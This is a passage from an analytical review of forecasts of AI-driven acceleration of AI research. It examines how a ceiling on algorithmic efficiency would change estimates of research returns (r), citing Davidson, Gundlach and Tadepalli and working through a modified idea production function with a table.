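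He defended the estimates as better than nothing, because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements beyond the brain but turned up several. That is a reason to think the ceiling is well above the brain. It doesn't justify the upper end of the range, since people can only list improvements they have thought of.

Another commenter added up the high guesses again and got 10^14 instead of 10^12. Davidson agreed and reran the simulation with the limit raised from 10^10 to 10^16 above the brain. The chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year barely changed, but the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose by about 10 percentage points, from about 15 percent. The limit therefore affects how far an acceleration could go much more than whether it begins.

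The authors had also argued that such large gains would be unprecedented, because the largest well-supported saving they knew of at a fixed level of performance was about 100-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has since reported that algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Even this figure is a poor guide to the largest saving possible at the frontier, because the resources needed to reach an easy target may already be near their minimum, while those needed for harder targets can still fall much further. Davidson accepted that the lack of larger savings at fixed targets was weaker evidence than he had thought.

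Progress could also stop well short of any ceiling. Since most of the measured gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues warn that regulation or limits on energy or chip supply could substantially slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers would then see small savings because training runs had stopped growing, even if much better algorithms were possible.

### Returns to research near a limit

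The floor example shows how a ceiling would enter an estimate of r. With a starting cost of 1,000 and a floor of 10, A can rise at most 100-fold. Call this maximum M. The removable share of the cost at any moment is 1 − A/M, and an idea that cuts only the removable part has its percentage effect reduced to that share. Adding this to the idea production function gives

(growth rate of A) = θ · A^(−β) · S^λ · (1 − A/M)

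An analyst who fits the usual equation over a short period would overestimate β by (A/M)/(1 − A/M). The table shows the effect when λ is 1 and the underlying β is 1/2, which makes r equal to 2 when A is far from the ceiling.

| A as a share of its maximum | Amount added to β | Measured r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.11 |

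A record from the first row looks the same whether efficiency can still rise a million-fold or a trillion-fold. If m is one, the feedback loop keeps accelerating until A reaches a third of its maximum, when fewer than two doublings remain. In this equation, a past estimate of r is therefore almost no help in predicting a ceiling.

Real returns could fall much earlier, because an AI system has many parts with separate ceilings. Kernel improvements may run out after one doubling while training data can still improve a lot. Tadepalli notes that developers have already made the one-time gains from removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. If researchers use up one source of gains after another, r declines gradually, and an estimate from a period with many easy gains will be too high for later periods. Davidson thinks there is a good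 chance that r will fall below the threshold within ten further tenfold gains, even if it starts above it.

Tadepalli leaves such limits out of his calibration. He assumes that efficiency responds to technology with the same elasticity at every level, and he defines an explosion by what happens as technology rises indefinitely. He puts the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates only if this value is above one. He puts the returns for capability at 3.45, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

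No simulation with a finite ceiling could meet that definition, but the results can still apply to the period before the ceiling matters, which could be long. If A is efficiency itself and λ is one, a central value of 1.07 means a β of about 0.93. In the equation above, the returns would then fall below one when efficiency reached about 6 percent of its maximum, four doublings short of the ceiling. Progress would accelerate for about 36 doublings before that point if the ceiling were 10^12 times the starting efficiency, but for only about 13 if it were 10^5 times.
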